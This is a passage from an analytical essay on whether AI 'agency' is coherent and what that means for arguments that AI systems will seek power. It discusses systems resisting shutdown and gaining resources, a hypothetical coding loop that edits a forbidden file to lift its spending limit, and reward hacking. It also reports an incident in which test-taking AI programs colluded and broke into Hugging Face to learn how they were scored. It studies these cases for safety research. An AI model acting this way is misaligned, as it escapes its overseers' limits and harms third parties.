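2. Some of these agents will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. An agent with such a goal will try to gain resources and prevent people from switching it off, because this will help it achieve the goal.

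We can now replace "agent" with a description of a weak pseudo-agent:

1. Companies will build highly capable systems that reliably produce certain results in familiar conditions.
2. Some of these results will differ from what the developers intended.
3. If gaining resources or preventing a shutdown would help to produce such a result, the system will do so, even if it has never done anything similar.

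Few would dispute that companies will build such systems, since they already sell systems that are reliable at many tasks. Unintended results are also well documented. In one example Carlsmith mentions, a program rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks. But the last premise now needs a great deal of evidence, because a system can be reliable in familiar conditions without finding new methods in unfamiliar ones, as the household robot is.

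The other version describes a system much closer to the far end of the spectrum:

1. Companies will build highly capable systems that predict the effects of many possible actions, including gaining resources and preventing a shutdown, and take whichever action would best produce a certain result, even in unfamiliar conditions.
2. Some of these results will differ from what the developers intended.
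3. If gaining resources or preventing a shutdown would best produce such a result, the system will do so.

The last premise is now true almost by definition, but it is far from obvious that companies will build such systems. The evidence about unintended results is also weaker. The boat program shows that training can reward the wrong thing, but it was very different from the system described here. Developers might have either more or less control over the goals of a system that understands what they want.

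Both versions also need evidence that gaining power would help. Grace notes that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. A system with short-term goals may likewise have little use for power.

An argument is invalid if its first premise uses the weak version of agency and its last uses the strong one. Not everyone who worries about power-seeking makes this mistake. Carlsmith warns that people may confuse weaker and stronger concepts at different points in their reasoning, and says he tried to build the predictions he needs into his definitions. He therefore uses something like the strong version throughout, and has to defend the claim that people will build systems that fit it.

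He argues that planning with a broad understanding of the world is useful for many tasks, and that it might also emerge from training aimed only at good performance. But he notes that translation and protein classification don't seem to need it, and that specialised systems have advantages. Grace adds that if strongly goal-directed systems tend to do damage, customers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed ones, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules. But she expects companies to choose more goal-direction than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

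Carlsmith's estimates show how much confusing the two senses could matter. In 2021, he split the argument into six steps and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps were true. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, though by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate above 10%. The first two steps are that it will become feasible to build the dangerous kind of system and that people will have strong incentives to do so. If someone understood these steps in such a weak sense that both became certain, but kept his 2021 figures for the rest, the result would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, nearly double the 2021 figure because of the change in meaning alone.

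### Saying what systems do

Proponents can also restate the argument without referring to agents or goals, as Carlsmith sketches in a footnote. His version starts with a system that has behaved in ways that promote a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behaviour to extend to a new circumstance, and gaining power there would promote the same type of outcome, then we should expect the system to gain power.

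The safety concern depends largely on whether a system that works around ordinary obstacles will also work around limits set by people. Suppose a coding loop has learned to get tests to pass by installing missing packages and switching servers when one is down. It then runs into a spending limit, which it could raise by editing a file it isn't supposed to touch. Its record gives some reason to expect that it will edit the file, but if its developers penalised every unauthorised edit during training, there is also reason to expect that it won't. Carlsmith recognises that the case is weaker for a system whose training selected against any visible power-seeking.

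The restated argument is no stronger than the original, but it is easier to test. Experimenters can set up the spending limit and see what happens, then try other obstacles that the loop could get around by exceeding its authority. They can also block one way around an obstacle and see whether the loop finds another. If it does so in many unfamiliar situations, it is doing what people usually mean by "trying". But experimenters also want to know about systems and situations that don't exist yet, and predicting those requires some theory of how behaviour extends to new cases.

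Much of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can be described without words like "agent" or "goal". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that AI programs from OpenAI, which were supposed to be working in isolation on a security test, had exchanged messages and files with one another, and that hundreds of them had joined in breaking into the site. These findings are about messages, files and access, so they would be just as alarming whatever METR called the programs. METR also judged that the programs seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This judgement is less certain than the record of events because METR had to infer it, but it helps explain why programs taking a test would break into another company's site. It also supports predictions, for example that the programs would have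 kept looking for the scoring method even if they had already found the answers, and that hiding the answers better would not have stopped them. METR could compare these two possible aims without a general definition of agency.

### Catastrophe without agency in the AI

An AI system might also help cause a catastrophe without being an agent in any sense, because people could supply the goals and the strategy. The Stuxnet program, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, was very sophisticated, but people chose the target, studied the equipment and planned the attack. Suppose a system were far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and military analysis but did nothing until somebody asked. A small group could use it to take control of a country's infrastructure and never give up power. The group would decide when to act and when to hide.

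The group and the system together form an agent, so the danger still comes from agency, but this doesn't help the sceptic, because nobody needs a new definition to establish that people have goals. It still matters in practice whether people direct the system or it pursues its own goals. People who direct such a system can supervise only so many at once, and they have to communicate with it and with each other in ways that police and intelligence agencies could detect. Controls on who can use the system would help against these people, but might do little about a system that pursued its own goals.

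Ngo mentions that AI systems could also gain power without seeking it, because people hand it over. Companies and governments might let AI systems make more and more of their decisions because the systems do it better or more cheaply, until people no longer know how to make those decisions themselves. Carlsmith thinks that harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, since they can use only the power they already have and won't resist when people try to stop them. This seems right for the power grid, but it is less reassuring if the people who profit from a system resist attempts to stop it.

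These possibilities show that proving no AI system will ever be an agent would not prove that AI is safe. But they don't support the separate claim that AI systems will seek power of their own accord, so citing Stuxnet doesn't answer someone who finds that claim poorly supported.

### Whether confusion is a reason for caution

Some researchers argue that nobody understands agency well enough to build a powerful agent safely, because nobody understands it well enough to define it. This view is common in agent foundations, a mathematical field that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from a phrase that people in the field often use to argue for delaying advanced AI until they have done more research.

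The essay's author works in the field but thinks there is about a 65% chance that "confused" is the wrong description. Statistics, economics, decision theory and learning theory all study agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. Agency may just be intricate, as life is. The author would rather discuss specific open questions that matter for safety, such as how to build a learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it would mean for a system to reliably allow another to correct it (corrigibility).

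Several people disagreed in the comments. One argued that expected utility maximisation, the field's standard theory, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory exists. This commenter added that physicists before Einstein could also have said that they had many good equations involving space and time and should concentrate on specific problems, and they would have been wrong. The author replied that there is no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that making AI safe is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. Another commenter thought that, by that comparison, safety research had got about as far as the basic equation for how rockets accelerate.

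Part of this dispute is about whether researchers can study correction or trust without first understanding minds in general. The author called it a strategic mistake to ask what a mind is in order to learn what trust is. One commenter replied that a system that can modify itself may lose whatever made it accept correction, and that one can't tell which features will last without knowing how such minds work. This concern is serious for a system that rewrites itself extensively but applies much less to a coding loop whose parameters stay fixed, so the answer may depend on which systems people build.

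Another commenter wanted the kind of clarity that a nuclear engineer has, who can calculate how much energy and radiation a power station will produce, predict how it might fail, and prepare for that. Nobody can do this for an advanced AI system, which is a good reason for caution about building one that could do serious damage. But the lack of a theory doesn't alone show that there is danger. People have no theory of agency for spreadsheets either, and nobody worries that spreadsheets will seize power. Ignorance also weakens predictions of disaster as much as it weakens reassurances. It supports caution only if there is an independent reason to suspect danger, such as a system that has repeatedly got around restrictions in tests.

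One participant did not expect agents to have a precise definition and thought AI safety didn't need one. On this view, agents are a cluster of things that tend to share properties such as learning and planning, and it is more useful to discuss the relevant properties of a particular system than to classify borderline cases. When somebody responded with a list of about 20 cases, the first participant counted a dog, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, called a thermostat a very weak agent or not an agent at all, and said evolution was not an agent.

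Another commenter wanted to reserve the word "agent" for things that maintain themselves and set their own goals, and remarked that nobody needs to make a hammer corrigible. That is true, but engineers do need to be able to correct a coding loop that gets around its spending limit, even if a user set all its goals.

### What a guarantee would need

Rough criteria for agency are often good enough for a warning. Suppose a laboratory has 200 systems, 20 of which would resist correction in some situation. A crude test for goal-directedness flags 18 of those 20 and 18 of the other 180. Half of the 36 flagged systems are harmless, but examining those 36 takes much less work than examining all 200 and still finds most of the dangerous ones. People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can still agree that this is worth doing.

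The same test clears 164 systems, two of which are dangerous, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. The problem gets worse if developers adjust their systems until they pass, since they may end up with dangerous systems that the test misses, much as companies can stay just below a legal threshold. Somebody who promises that a system is not an agent is claiming that it lacks some property in every situation it might face, and checking that claim requires knowing exactly what the property is.

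Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up scientific research. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They want to keep the intelligence and remove as much of the other two as possible.

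Whether a Scientist AI would be an agent depends on the definition. Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner, and that its plans may be about how to use its own computing resources. A Scientist AI might well have to decide which theories to examine next, which would make it a planner in his sense. But Ngo thought that a question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism. Two people could therefore agree completely on how a Scientist AI works and still disagree about whether it is the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues promised.

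A system that only answers questions can still affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a forecasting system announces 5%. If the system announces 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Either forecast is correct once the system has announced it. A common way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. Announcing 5% scores 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20 on average, while announcing 99% scores 0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06. If developers train the system to maximise this score on forecasts that people read and act on, it could learn to make forecasts that cause banks to fail.

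Calling a forecasting system "non-agentic" doesn't rule out answers that depend on what people will do after reading them, but developers could explicitly require that they don't. They could first ask for the probability that a bank will fail if nobody acts on the forecast, which is the same whether or not anyone publishes it. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents suggests a way to check the requirement, in which an experimenter changes what happens after an answer and lets the system learn of the change. For this purpose, the system would pass if its answers stayed the same.

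An experimenter can try only some of the possible questions, however, so a guarantee also needs a reason to expect the same result for the rest. *We are confused about agency* notes that programmers can write programs whose behaviour they can verify, although no method can verify every program. Similarly, researchers might be able to design a question-answering system that provably meets the requirement, even if they could never tell whether an arbitrary network did. But a proof about an ideal design wouldn't automatically apply to a trained network that only approximates it.

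Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A programmer could ask it which of a hundred commands is most likely to make a failing test pass, run that command, report the result and ask again. The model would only be estimating probabilities, but the whole program would be a coding loop. With different questions, the program could pursue almost any goal. A guarantee therefore has to specify whether it covers only the model or also the software that people build around it.
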